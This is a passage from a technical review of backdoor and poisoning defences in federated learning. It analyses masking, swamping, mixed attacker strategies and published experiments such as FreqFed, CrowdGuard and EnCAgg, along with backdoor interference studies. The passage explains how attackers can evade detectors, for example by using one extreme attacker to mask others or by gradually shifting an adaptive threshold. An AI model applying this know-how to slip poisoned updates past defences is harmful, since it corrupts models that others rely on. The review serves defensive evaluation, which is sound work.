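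For example, suppose strategy C raises the score for an update's length by 3 and leaves its direction normal, while strategy D does the reverse. The two scores are independent, again with a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerated false positive rate is still 2.3%. A detector that uses only the length score has a recall of 84% on C and 2% on D. One that rejects a client if either score exceeds about 2.28 has a recall of 77% on both. The hardest mixture is half C and half D, and a likelihood ratio test built for it would do slightly better than 77%. But no detector can reach 84% on both, because *Certified Alpha Capacity* proves that when two different alternatives are equally strong, no single test is best against both.

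The weighted average still holds for each detector here. The mixture hurts the defender because it rules out a detector specialised in one attack. In this example the defender loses at most seven percentage points, provided they knew about both attacks and measured both length and direction.

### Relative detectors and masking

The weighted average relies on each strategy having a fixed recall. With a relative detector, whether an update passes depends on what the other clients send, so recall on a strategy changes with the mix of updates.

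Suppose eleven honest clients score 0, five attackers score 3 and four attackers score 10. The detector splits the scores into two clusters, keeping the spread inside each as small as possible, and rejects the smaller cluster. The gap between 3 and 10 is wider than the gap between 0 and 3, so the four attackers who score 10 form one cluster and everyone else forms the other. The detector therefore rejects only those four and accepts the other five attackers along with the honest clients.

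If all nine attackers had scored 3, the detector would have rejected all of them, and the same is true if all nine had scored 10. Recall is 100% on each strategy alone but only 44% on the mixture, which would be impossible for a fixed-score detector. Other compositions are worse still:

| Attackers scoring 3 | Attackers scoring 10 | Recall after one split |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 1 | 11% |
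| 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 1 | 8 | 89% |
| 0 | 9 | 100% |

In the second row, a single extreme attacker keeps the detector from catching the other eight. A second pass over the remaining clients would catch them, because the split would then fall between 0 and 3. But repeated passes need a stopping rule, or the detector will go on to split the honest clients. Krauß and Dmitrienko's defence MESAS, for example, repeats its pruning until statistical tests show no more signs of an attack.

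Statisticians call this effect masking. *Outliagnostics* (2019) defines it as a case in which one point counts as an outlier only after another is removed. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives an example with 54 measurements. A test for one outlier narrowly fails to flag the largest, 6.01, because two other high values, 5.42 and 5.34, inflate the standard deviation (the test statistic is 3.118, just below the critical value of 3.158). An analyst who removes outliers one at a time and stops at the first negative result would find none, whereas a test that allows for up to ten outliers finds three.

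A detector based on the mean and standard deviation, like that of Han and colleagues, has the same weakness. If eleven honest clients score 0, five attackers score 3 and four attackers score 10, the cut-off with $\lambda=0.5$ is 4.7, so the attackers at 3 pass. If the four attackers at 10 had been honest and scored 0, the cut-off would have been 1.4 and the detector would have caught the five at 3.

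Identical attackers can also mask one another. If four of ten clients have the same high score and the other six score 0, the four are always 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, because raising their score raises the mean and the standard deviation in proportion. A cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations or more would never reject them. This probably helps explain why the lowest value of $\lambda$ worked best for Han and colleagues, who had the same proportion of malicious clients. With ten clients, a cut-off of three standard deviations can never reject anyone, because no score can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean.

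In that situation, the defender would benefit if the attackers differed. If the four scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations would catch the highest on the first pass and one more on each of the next three. In the simulations in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), masking was also worse when the outliers were clustered than when they were dispersed. A mixture can therefore hide attackers or expose them, depending on the detector and how far apart the attackers' scores are. There was also less masking in these simulations with robust statistics, which extreme values barely affect. The median is robust because a minority of clients cannot move it beyond the range of the honest scores.

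Swamping is the opposite error, in which outliers make normal points look suspicious. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test* explains that masking can occur when the analyst tests for too few outliers, and swamping when the analyst tests for too many. Defences that need an estimate of the number of malicious clients face the same problem. The null strategy makes it worse because the number of malicious clients that attack may change every round, so an estimate that is right in one round can be too high or too low in another.

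Attackers can also cause swamping on purpose. Fenaux and colleagues noted that in Multi-Metrics, a detector that scores each update by its distances and angles to all the others, malicious updates influence the scores of honest clients. They therefore designed an adaptive attack to raise honest clients' scores as well as lower those of the malicious clients. It defeated the detector with four malicious clients out of twenty.

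Masking also limits their paper's general claim that outlier detection works better the further malicious updates deviate from honest ones. They measure deviation as the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. In the two-cluster example, moving one of the nine attackers from 3 to 10 raises the average deviation from 3 to about 3.8, but recall falls from 100% to 11%. Their claim is reasonable for attackers who behave alike, but in a mixture the average doesn't capture how the attackers differ from one another.

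### Small groups and rounds without an attack

Many clustering filters have a minimum cluster size, which is in effect another threshold. A group smaller than the minimum cannot form its own cluster, so the algorithm either marks its members as outliers or absorbs them into a larger cluster. For example, Yue and colleagues found that HDBSCAN, a widely used clustering algorithm, tended to group malicious clients' updates with honest ones when only 10% of clients were malicious.

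A mixture creates small groups of attackers even when the malicious share is large. In the earlier example, nine malicious clients choose among three attacks and the null strategy with equal probability. If the minimum cluster size is five, nine identical attackers can form a cluster, but in about 85% of random draws no attack has the five clients it needs. The outcome depends on what the defence does with clients that belong to no cluster. If it rejects them, the attackers gain nothing from splitting up, but honest clients with rare data will be rejected too. Yue and colleagues also report that FreqFed, a defence that uses HDBSCAN, resisted two attacks separately but failed when half the attackers used one and half used the other.

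Relative detectors also raise false alarms in rounds without an attack. A filter that always splits clients into two clusters and rejects the smaller one will reject someone even if every client is honest. If honest scores are normally distributed, the split usually falls near the middle, and the filter can reject almost half the clients. Under the same assumption, the cut-off Han and colleagues chose, half a standard deviation above the mean, would reject about 31% of honest clients.

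Han and colleagues largely avoid this problem by first checking whether an attack seems to be under way. CustodianFL compares each client's model with the previous global model and with the client's own earlier model, and filters clients only if one of these similarities falls below a separate threshold. With four of ten clients malicious, the check was correct in at least 93% of cases at the lowest threshold they tried. Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that statistical tests recognise attack-free rounds better than hard thresholds do.

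How often attack-free rounds occur depends on whether malicious clients draw their strategies independently or share one draw. If nine clients each independently play the null strategy with a probability of one quarter, all nine do so in about one round in 262,000. If one draw decides for the whole group, they all do so in a quarter of the rounds. An evaluator who tests only independent draws would hardly ever see how the detector behaves in an attack-free round.

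When random selection gives attackers the majority in a round, the smaller cluster is the honest one. *DROP* (2025) deals with this by keeping a penalty score for each client, which rises when the client lands in the suspicious cluster and falls when it does not. The score cannot fall below zero, so a malicious client cannot offset later penalties by behaving well before it attacks. It can presumably still lower a positive score by playing the null strategy for a while. Because the score carries over between rounds, recall on each strategy also depends on what the client did earlier, and the weighted average no longer applies.

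### Missed attackers and harm

Recall counts every missed update equally, but the damage may depend on very few of them. When Fenaux and colleagues ran their adaptive attack on plain averaging, the attack success rate was 99.62% with one malicious client out of twenty and 99.99% with eight. Against an attack this strong, a detector that removes seven of the eight malicious clients has a recall of 87.5% but barely lowers the attack success rate.

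In such cases, the probability that at least one malicious update gets through matters more than recall. Suppose nine clients use strategy A from the earlier example, for which the detector's recall is 97.7%. At least one malicious update gets through in 19% of rounds. If one of the nine clients switches to strategy B, recall falls only to 90.3%, but the probability that at least one gets through rises to 74%.

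Coordination matters here too. Suppose each of the nine chooses A or B with equal probability. Average recall is 64.3% whether or not they coordinate, but coordination changes how often the detector stops every malicious update in a round. This happens in about 2% of rounds if they choose independently, and in about 41% if one coin toss decides for all nine. In nearly all of the rounds that make up that 41%, they use A.

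Moderate recall may be enough against a weak attack. The pixel-pattern backdoor that Krauß and Dmitrienko tested was only partly effective even when nine clients planted it and there was no defence, so a detector that missed two or three of the nine would probably prevent the backdoor altogether. Because attackers trade strength against stealth, the updates a detector misses may also be the least harmful ones.

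Damage can also build up from one round to the next. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how missing one type of untargeted attack can lead to errors on another. Attackers who imitate honest updates get through first and corrupt the global model. Honest clients then train from the corrupted model, and their next updates lie unusually far apart, which helps hide cruder attacks designed to defeat Krum. A threshold calibrated on honest updates from an uncorrupted model is then wrong for the honest clients as well. This limits where the weighted average applies, even for fixed-score detectors, because the scores for each strategy may change once another strategy has succeeded.

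### When randomising helps the attacker

In game theory, a player who chooses at random among several options uses a mixed strategy. A mixed population is a different idea, since an attacker can assign five clients to one attack and four to another without leaving anything to chance. Against a fixed defence that the attacker knows, chance brings no advantage. Let $u(c)$ be the attacker's expected success with composition $c$, and let $Q(c)$ be the probability of drawing that composition. Then

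$$\sum_{c} Q(c)\,u(c)\;\le\;\max_{c} u(c)$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest term. At least one composition does as well as the random draw, and the attacker could simply use it every time. (If it matters which client uses which attack, the same argument applies to the full assignment of attacks to clients.)

The attacker's best composition may still contain several strategies. In the two-cluster example, if each of the nine malicious clients chooses a score of 3 or 10 with equal probability, average recall is about 50%. If the attacker instead assigns a score of 10 to one client and 3 to the other eight, recall falls to 11%. The attacker benefits from giving clients different scores, but loses much of that benefit by choosing the scores at random. Against a fixed-score detector, an attacker who only wants to minimise recall has no reason to mix strategies and should give every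 client the one with the lowest recall.

This is the main argument for searching for the worst composition as well as testing random ones. Independent draws with equal probabilities produce the composition of eight and one only about 1.8% of the time. An evaluator who made twenty draws would probably miss it, and averaging the results would hide it if it did occur. With nine clients that all attack, there are only ten compositions to test for two attacks and 55 for three. When there are too many to test, the evaluator has to search, and the worst composition found shows only that the defence can do at least that badly.

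Randomness can matter when the defender learns from earlier rounds. Strategies C and D alter an update's length and direction respectively. If the attackers always use C, a defender who can check only one of these properties each round will learn to check length and achieve 84% recall. If they alternate between C and D, the defender can learn the pattern. If they choose at random with equal probability each round, recall averages 43% whichever check the defender runs. A defender who can run both checks together gets 77% recall without predicting anything, so unpredictability helps attackers mainly when the defender can run only one kind of check. It may also help against defences that keep records of individual clients, since a client that follows a fixed schedule is easier to recognise.

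A detector that learns can also give the attacker a reason to be systematic. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, describes a detector that keeps updating its threshold from recent data. An attacker who knows this can feed it slightly unusual but still acceptable values, gradually moving the threshold until a real attack passes. This would probably work better than random behaviour, and a test that only draws strategies at random each round would be unlikely to reveal the weakness.

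An attacker who does not know the defence has a different reason to mix. If every client uses C, recall is 84% when the server checks length and 2% when it checks direction. Choosing between C and D at random gives an expected recall of 43% in both cases, which protects the attacker against a bad guess. But assigning half the clients to C and half to D gives the same average without randomness, and makes it likely that some updates get through under either defence.

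## Experiments with different attack methods in one training run

Few experiments use different attack methods in the same training run. In the most direct one, Yue and colleagues divided the malicious clients into two groups, each of which attacked the same model with a different method. They trained models with 30 clients for 100 rounds on three datasets: UCI-HAR (smartphone recordings of 30 people's movements), F-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The data were non-IID in all three cases, and up to 50% of the clients were malicious.

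Three of their attacks matter for the mixed tests. Neurotoxin is a backdoor attack that changes parameters that honest updates barely alter, so honest training is slow to overwrite the changes. Inner-product manipulation is an untargeted attack whose updates point against the average honest update. Relocated orthogonal perturbation, also untargeted, pushes the model sideways from the direction it has been moving, which is harder to detect.

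The experiments cover three scenarios. In the first, Yue and colleagues run each attack alone and average the results over all the attacks. They have in mind a company that trains a separate model for each region, where different models may face different attackers but no model faces a mixture of attacks. In the second scenario, half the malicious clients use Neurotoxin and the other half use one of the two untargeted attacks, all in the same round. In the third, the attackers switch methods between rounds.

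Some complete failures do not show in the averages for the first scenario. FreqFed, a clustering filter, looks resilient on average when 20% to 50% of clients are malicious, but it is vulnerable to attackers who reverse the sign of their updates. Centered clipping limits how far an update can lie from a running average of past updates. It failed completely on all three datasets against relocated orthogonal perturbation, an attack that exploits that average.

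### Whether "attack impact" captures a backdoor

Yue and colleagues score every run by its attack impact,

$$I=|\psi_o-\psi^*|$$

where $\psi_o$ is the model's test accuracy without attackers and $\psi^*$ is its test accuracy under attack. This suits untargeted attacks, but the attack impact of a good backdoor is close to zero even if it works every time.

Attack success rate and attack impact can give very different results. In *FreqFed*, Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023) ran Neurotoxin against an undefended word-prediction model. The attack success rate was 100%, while main-task accuracy fell from 19.8% to 16.2%. That is an attack impact of 3.6 percentage points, by which the attack would seem to have narrowly failed.

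Yue and colleagues report no attack success rates, so a low impact under Neurotoxin does not show whether the backdoor worked. A high impact means the attack damaged the model in general, which someone planting a backdoor would normally try to avoid. Their results are therefore good evidence on whether a mixture can get past a defence and do damage, but weak evidence on whether a defence stops backdoors.

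### How FreqFed failed against a combination

FreqFed treats a model's parameters as a signal. The server applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the parameters as a sum of wave patterns of increasing frequency, and keeps only the low-frequency coefficients, about an eighth of the total. Fereidooni and colleagues chose these because most of the energy in a network's weights is at low frequencies and networks learn low frequencies first, so they expected a backdoor to affect these coefficients too. The server then measures the angle between every pair of clients' low-frequency coefficients, groups the clients with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN and averages only the models in the largest cluster.

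FreqFed worked well against one attack at a time. With 25% of clients malicious, it lowered Neurotoxin's success rate on word prediction from 100% to 0%. In a test on CIFAR-10 with several pixel-pattern backdoors at once, it lowered the success rate from 97.6% to 0%. Fereidooni and colleagues found that FreqFed worked as long as fewer than half the clients were malicious.

Yue and colleagues likewise found that FreqFed withstood Neurotoxin and inner-product manipulation when each was used alone. This is as expected, because FreqFed keeps the largest cluster of updates. Attackers who share a method send similar updates (identical ones, for inner-product manipulation), so they tend to form their own cluster, which is smaller than the honest majority's. But when half the attackers used one method and half used the other, the clustering failed and the model's performance fell sharply.

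The reported results do not show which updates the filter accepted, so the exact cause is uncertain. Masking is one likely explanation. Updates that point against the honest average are extreme, so the Neurotoxin updates may look close enough to the honest ones by comparison to join their cluster. Group size could also matter. If six of the 30 clients are malicious, each method has only three clients, which may be too few for HDBSCAN to recognise as a cluster. Measuring recall separately for each attack would help to decide between these explanations.

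The version of FreqFed used may also have affected the result. In Fereidooni and colleagues' pseudocode, clients return their whole trained model and the server transforms it. Yue and colleagues instead describe transforming the updates. They also say that frequency-based defences assume attackers concentrate their changes in the high frequencies, which is the opposite of what FreqFed's designers expected. Evaluators trying to reproduce the result should test both versions.

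### Why Balance did better against combinations

Balance showed the opposite pattern. It comes from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), which deals with networks that have no server. Each client there compares its neighbours' models with its own and decides which to accept. Yue and colleagues adapted it to a server that holds 100 reference examples. The server computes its own update $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ from those examples and, in round $t$ of $T$, accepts client $i$'s update if

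$$\lVert \Delta_{\text{ref}}-\Delta_i\rVert \le \varphi\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{ref}}\rVert$$

The settings $\varphi$ and $\kappa$ control how much distance the server allows and how quickly it tightens the limit as training goes on.

Neurotoxin alone had an attack impact above 40% on Balance when the malicious share was between 20% and 50%. When the attack mixed Neurotoxin with either of the untargeted methods, the impact stayed below 40%.

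The difference between the two defences is consistent with FreqFed being a relative detector and Balance a fixed-score one. FreqFed compares clients with one another. Balance compares each update only with the server's reference, so mixing two attacks should not lower Balance's expected recall below its recall on the worse one.

A simpler explanation for Balance's improvement, that half as many clients used Neurotoxin in the mixed runs, may not be enough. When six of 30 clients used Neurotoxin and there were no other attackers, the impact was above 40%. A mixed run with twelve attackers also had six Neurotoxin clients, plus six using another attack, but its impact was below 40%. If both results are for the same dataset, the impact was lower with more attackers. The second attack may have interfered with Neurotoxin, or the difference may be chance. Yue and colleagues offer no explanation.

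Balance also looked much better in *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark of backdoors in networks without a server, which rated it the most stable defence as the share of malicious clients rose from 15% to 50%. Those tests included Neurotoxin on activity-recognition data, with one attack per run. The two results do not contradict each other, because *BackDFL* measures attack success rate and its clients use their own models as the reference. A defence's results are hard to interpret without knowing the set-up and the measure.

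### Choosing or stacking rules

Yue and colleagues concluded from the single-attack tests that every existing defence failed against at least one attack, so they built two hybrid defences from existing ones.

Hybrid-R requires reference data. In each round, the server applies every rule in its collection to the same updates, which gives one candidate model per rule. It tests the candidates on its 100 reference examples and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

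Hybrid-NR works without reference data. The server again applies every rule, but then passes the results to a final rule, FreqFed in these experiments, which treats them as client updates. In the formula, the first rules all work in parallel on the original updates and only FreqFed works on their results, although the description compares the method to a series of filters that each clean the output of the last. FreqFed therefore clusters a handful of candidate updates instead of 30 client updates. This presumably works when most of the rules produce something similar and sound, and fails when one attack defeats most of them in the same way.

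In the first scenario, both hybrids kept the average attack impact well below 10% when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. They also beat all the other defences when two groups attacked at once, including the combination that defeated FreqFed. They avoided the large accuracy losses that each of the other defences suffered in at least one case, though they were not the best against every attack. Reference data did not always help. Hybrid-R did worse than Hybrid-NR against one untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, possibly because reusing the same 100 examples led to overfitting.

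The third scenario, in which attackers switched methods between rounds, gave similar results. This scenario is easier for a detector that judges each round separately, because each round contains only one kind of attack. Hybrid-R can change rules when the attackers change methods. The scenario is harder for defences that carry information from one round to the next, such as centered clipping, which keeps a running average.

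The hybrids are slower because the server has to run every rule. Yue and colleagues measured these execution times, in seconds:

| Dataset | Krum | FreqFed | Hybrid-R | Hybrid-NR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-HAR | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| F-MNIST | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.57 |

The hybrids take roughly four to six times as long as FreqFed. A server could shorten this by running the rules in parallel, and even 1.57 seconds is probably short compared with the time clients need for training. The extra time would matter more with much larger models or thousands of clients, since the number of comparisons Krum makes grows with the square of the number of clients.

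The way Hybrid-R chooses a rule is a more serious problem for backdoor defence. Its reference examples are ordinary inputs without triggers, so a rule that admits a backdoor can score as well as one that stops it, or better. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) compared several defences against a backdoor on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data. Krum gave a main-task accuracy of 63.8% and an attack success rate of 100%. The paper's own defence removed every malicious model and gave an accuracy of 62.0% and an attack success rate of 0%. A server that chose between these two by accuracy on ordinary inputs would have picked the model with the backdoor.

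Krum and trimmed mean also need the number of attackers, which the server in this experiment is not supposed to know. Anyone who repeats the test should report the number they used, since the correct number would give the hybrids an unfair advantage.

Yue and colleagues also designed an untargeted attack, TrapSetter, to look for weaknesses in the hybrids. When 30% to 50% of clients were malicious, its impact under Hybrid-R was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than that of the other attacks. Each TrapSetter client draws two of its settings at random, so the attackers use the same method at different strengths and are a mixed population only in a limited sense. Fenaux and colleagues warn more generally that combined defences often merge components of the same type, which leaves a gap that an adaptive attacker can exploit.

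### Two groups that poison different amounts of data

Attackers can also use the same method to plant a backdoor but differ in strength. Rieger and colleagues tested this because they suspected an adaptive attacker might vary strength in this way against their defence, CrowdGuard, which compares models with one another.

CrowdGuard has clients check each other's models. Each client runs the models on its own data, inside a secure part of the processor that keeps their contents private, and measures how the output of every layer differs from that of the global model. It then runs statistical tests for signs that some models are poisoned. If it finds any, it clusters the models into two groups and removes the smaller one. The client repeats the tests on the remaining models until it finds no more signs of poisoning, then sends its verdicts to the server, which combines them and discards any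 that look manipulated.

The standard test had 20 clients, nine of them malicious, and used an adaptive attack that imitated honest models. In the mixed version, one group of attackers poisoned 10% of its data and the other poisoned 30%. Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard still identified every honest and every poisoned model, and they attribute this to the repeated removal.

That explanation is plausible. The group that poisons 30% of its data probably stands out more and could mask the weaker group, which only a second pass would then find.

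However, this test is less informative than it may seem, because CrowdGuard had already achieved perfect detection when all attackers poisoned the same share of their data, at every level from 10% to 90%. Rieger and colleagues describe the result for the mixture in words and give no results for other defences, so we cannot tell whether the mixture was difficult. A version of CrowdGuard that removes only one group would have been a useful comparison. If it missed the weaker attackers, we could attribute CrowdGuard's success to the repeated removal.

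The stopping rule could also cause trouble in a mixture. CrowdGuard stops once it has removed just under half of all the models, which means nine with 20 clients, to avoid discarding honest ones. The standard test also has nine attackers, so if the procedure removed one honest model by mistake, one attacker would get through. It would probably be one of the weaker ones, because those are removed last. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could let attackers through in theory, but in their experiments CrowdGuard always removed the malicious models first.

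In another test, half the attackers planted one backdoor and half planted a second one with a different trigger and target label. CrowdGuard again had a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of zero.

### Attackers that switch on and off

In the experiments described so far, every malicious client attacks in every round. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead let each malicious client decide independently in each round whether to attack or send an honest update. In this report's terms, each malicious client draws again every round from a list of two strategies, one of which is the null strategy.

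The defence, also called EnCAgg, relies on a few clients that the server knows to be honest. It reduces each update to the two dimensions in which the updates vary most, then groups the updates by density. It bases the distance threshold for grouping on the distances between the known honest clients' updates, and keeps the group closest to them. It then tries to recover honest updates that were left out because they were unusual.

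Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks, one per run, with 10% or 60% of clients malicious. In all three runs, they measured only the loss of ordinary performance. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients under an attack called "Little Is Enough", which makes changes small enough to pass for normal variation.

| Defence | No attack | 2 malicious | 12 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
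| None (plain averaging) | 82.0 | 37.1 | 16.8 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 17.2 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 20.2 |
| FLGuardian (clusters layer by layer) | 81.4 | 80.4 | 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

EnCAgg's result with twelve malicious clients is impressive, but most of the defences it was compared with had no trusted clients or data, so they could not be expected to work against a malicious majority.

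The experiment cannot show the effect of switching attacks on and off, because Zhang and colleagues do not give the probability that a malicious client attacks in a given round, and they ran no comparison in which the same clients always attacked. If each of twelve malicious clients attacks with a probability of one half, malicious updates make up at least half of the 20 in only about 2% of rounds. If the probability is 90%, they do so in about 89% of rounds. Readers therefore cannot tell whether honest updates had the majority nearly always or only rarely in the test reported in the "12 malicious" column.

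The experiment also does not test the main reason for switching. Zhang and colleagues explain that malicious clients might behave well for a time to earn a higher trust score. But as they describe the rival defences, each one evaluates every round separately and keeps no record of a client's past. Clients therefore could not build up trust with those defences, and switching mainly changed the number of attackers per round in these tests.

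The results without attackers are relevant to rounds in which every malicious client happens not to attack. DPFLA, one of the rival defences, always splits the updates into two clusters and keeps the larger, so it discards honest updates whenever there is no attack. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 81.5%, only half a percentage point below plain averaging, so accuracy alone again does not reveal the false positives.

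EnCAgg also assumes that malicious updates resemble each other more than honest ones do. This is reasonable when all attackers use the same method, as they did here, but it might not hold when they use several methods in the same round. The known honest clients might compensate for this, since the server uses them to decide which cluster to trust.

Other studies include attackers whose behaviour changes over time, but do not test the effect of that change separately. Fereidooni and colleagues allow attackers to behave honestly in some rounds, but their main tests vary the attack, the data and the share of malicious clients. In *Dynamic backdoor attacks against federated learning*, each malicious client shifts its effort from planting the backdoor to staying close to the global model as the backdoor begins to work. Its updates could therefore be easy to detect early on and harder later, even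 though its method stays the same.

### Many attacks assigned at random

Jiang and colleagues used the widest mixture, testing their defence FedGuard against one backdoor attack and six untargeted attacks in the same run. In the main experiments, with 30 clients and 30 rounds, they assigned each attack to at least one client if there were enough malicious clients, and gave the remaining malicious clients attacks at random.

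They also ran a smaller test with eight clients, seven of them malicious, in which each malicious client used a different attack. They counted how often each defence accepted each attacker over ten rounds, so recall can be calculated for each attack. FLTrust rejected the backdoor client and two of the untargeted attackers in all ten rounds. It accepted two others every time, including one using "Little Is Enough", and a third in nine rounds out of ten. Its overall recall was 57%, but its recall for most of the individual attacks was much higher or lower.

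This breakdown is valuable, but the test is extreme. Only one of the eight clients was honest, so defences that rely on an honest majority could not be expected to work, and their failure is little evidence about mixtures. The one backdoor client also had to compete with six attackers trying to ruin the model. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy and how many attackers the defences missed, but not attack success rate, and did not run each attack alone for comparison. They used the same random seed in all experiments so that every defence would face the same attackers. This makes the comparison between defences fair, but it is unclear how much the result depends on that particular draw. FedGuard learns to recognise malicious models from simulated examples of known attacks, which may give it an advantage if the test uses the same attacks.

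### What the nearest designs leave untested

There does not seem to be a published experiment in which every malicious client independently draws one of several backdoor attacks or the null strategy, although one may exist. The closest designs each have some of the necessary parts:

| Experiment | How malicious clients differ | Null strategy | Main measure | Comparison with identical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
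| Yue and colleagues, two groups | One backdoor, one untargeted attack | No | Change in accuracy | Yes |
| Rieger and colleagues, two groups | Share of data poisoned | No | Recall and false positives | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attack or hold back each round | Yes | Accuracy | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Seven attacks, one a backdoor | No | Accuracy and missed attackers | No |

The most important gap concerns relative detectors such as FreqFed. Yue and colleagues showed that an even split between a backdoor and an untargeted attack can defeat a relative detector that withstands each attack alone. None of these studies has repeated that test with two different backdoor methods and measured the success rate of each. A mixture of backdoors is the more realistic threat, because an attacker who wants a working backdoor has little reason to also ruin the model with an untargeted attack.

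An even split is also only one of the 16 possible compositions for 15 attackers and two methods. Yue and colleagues leave uneven groups and larger numbers of groups to future work. An uneven split could be worse for the defender, since a single extreme attacker can mask the others. It could also be harmless if the smaller group is too weak to affect the clustering. Testing all 16 compositions would settle the question.

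The effect of attackers holding back in some rounds is just as uncertain. Measuring it would require a comparison run in which the same average number of clients attack in every round, and at least one defence that keeps a record of each client.

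## Whether several backdoors in one model help or hinder each other

If malicious clients plant several backdoors in one model, some may cause others to fail. An evaluator who doesn't know this may credit the defence with stopping backdoors that would have failed anyway. One backdoor can also help another succeed. Two studies reached apparently opposite conclusions. Both used centralised training, in which one party trains the model on a single pool of data, so their results do not apply directly to federated learning.

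### Attackers who weaken one another

In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) had up to 100 attackers poison a shared dataset without colluding. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The defender supplied 40% of the data and the attackers supplied the rest in equal parts. Each attacker poisoned 20% of its own part, so about 12% of the dataset was poisoned however many attackers there were. Each trigger was a different random pattern of coloured pixels.

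The table gives the mean attack success rate, with main-task accuracy in brackets, both in per cent:

| Attackers | Share of the pool each one poisoned | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 96.3 (96.1) | 92.5 (92.6) |
| 2 | 6% | 45.0 (89.6) | 45.4 (89.4) |
| 5 | 2.4% | 15.5 (87.5) | 22.3 (88.6) |
| 10 | 1.2% | 8.6 (72.2) | 12.7 (79.2) |
| 100 | 0.12% | 5.1 (68.1) | 9.3 (74.5) |

Datta and colleagues call this the backfiring effect. They attribute it to each trigger becoming a less distinctive sign of its target class as more triggers compete. Attackers could not avoid the effect by all poisoning more images. When one of five attackers doubled its poison rate to 40%, its success rate rose to 98% on MNIST and 53% on CIFAR-10, but when all five raised the rate to 90%, success fell to about 3% on MNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10. The poison rate setting also controls the trigger's size and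 density, so raising it changed the triggers as well as the number of poisoned images.

Competition between triggers does not easily explain some of these results. In the 90% test, all five attackers had the same target label, so more than half of the training pool combined an attacker's pattern with that label. A model trained on such data should choose the label often, yet it did so less often than chance. The size of the effect also varied between experiments. Four attackers on CIFAR-10, all with the target "bird", averaged 13% success in one experiment and 48% in another with the same stated settings. Accuracy fell too, although the total amount of poison stayed the same. An accuracy of 68% is very low for MNIST, so the models with many attackers were probably poor in general. Still, adding a second attacker roughly halved success in every experiment where both had the same target, so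 the attacks clearly interfered with each other to some extent in this set-up.

Datta and colleagues used this effect as a defence. The defender adds its own random triggers to clean images and keeps the correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore such patterns. Against a single attacker on CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate from 92.5% to 7.4%, but it also cut accuracy from 92.6% to 78.9%.

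### Attacks that one model learned together

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, found no general decline. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks at once, and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, with six. Each attack had its own target label, and no image contained two triggers. The triggers ranged from a single pixel to patterns blended into the whole image.

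Every attack kept its full number of poisoned images when the others joined it. On CIFAR-10 this was usually 1% of the dataset, and about 8% of all images were poisoned ones. On GTSRB the total was about 10%. The attack success rates without a defence, in per cent, were:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel patch | 92.9 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
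| Single pixel | 67.1 | 35.0 | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Blended noise | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Blended dimple pattern | 99.9 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stripes | 18.9 | 45.4 | 57.0 | 49.4 |
| Frequency change | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Optimised trigger | 75.6 | 99.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Average | 79.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 89.2 |

Main-task accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it was 91.8% with all the attacks together and averaged 91.9% with one attack at a time.

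On traffic signs, the single-pixel attack failed completely by itself but succeeded 93% of the time alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch, which sits in the same corner, made the network sensitive to that corner. This is plausible, but the two triggers also shared a corner on CIFAR-10, where the single-pixel attack lost about half its strength. One difference is that 4% of the traffic-sign images contained the single pixel, compared with 1% on CIFAR-10. Rerunning the mixture without the patch would test whether the patch was responsible.

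Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since the study gives one value per setting. The striped trigger alone succeeded 18.9% of the time without a defence, but about 40% of the time under three defences. A defence should not make an attack stronger, so the trigger's rise to 45% in the mixture may reflect variation between runs.

### Why the two findings differ

Datta and colleagues divided a fixed amount of poison among the attackers, whereas Alex and colleagues gave every attack its full amount. This difference probably cannot explain the whole conflict. With ten attackers, each of Datta's had 1.2% of the pool, slightly more than the usual 1% in the later study, yet the average success rate was 12.7% instead of 81%. With two attackers, each had 6% of the pool, yet its success rate fell by half. Random-pixel triggers may need more examples than the other kinds. Testing this would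 require running a single attacker with 6% or 1.2% of the pool.

A third study falls between the two designs. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, divided a fixed amount of poisoned data equally among ten different triggers on CIFAR-10. When 10% of the data was poisoned, or 1% per trigger, most of the triggers worked well together, even when they all had the same target. When only 0.2% was poisoned, or about ten images per trigger, their success rates varied widely, so dividing the poison matters when the shares become tiny.

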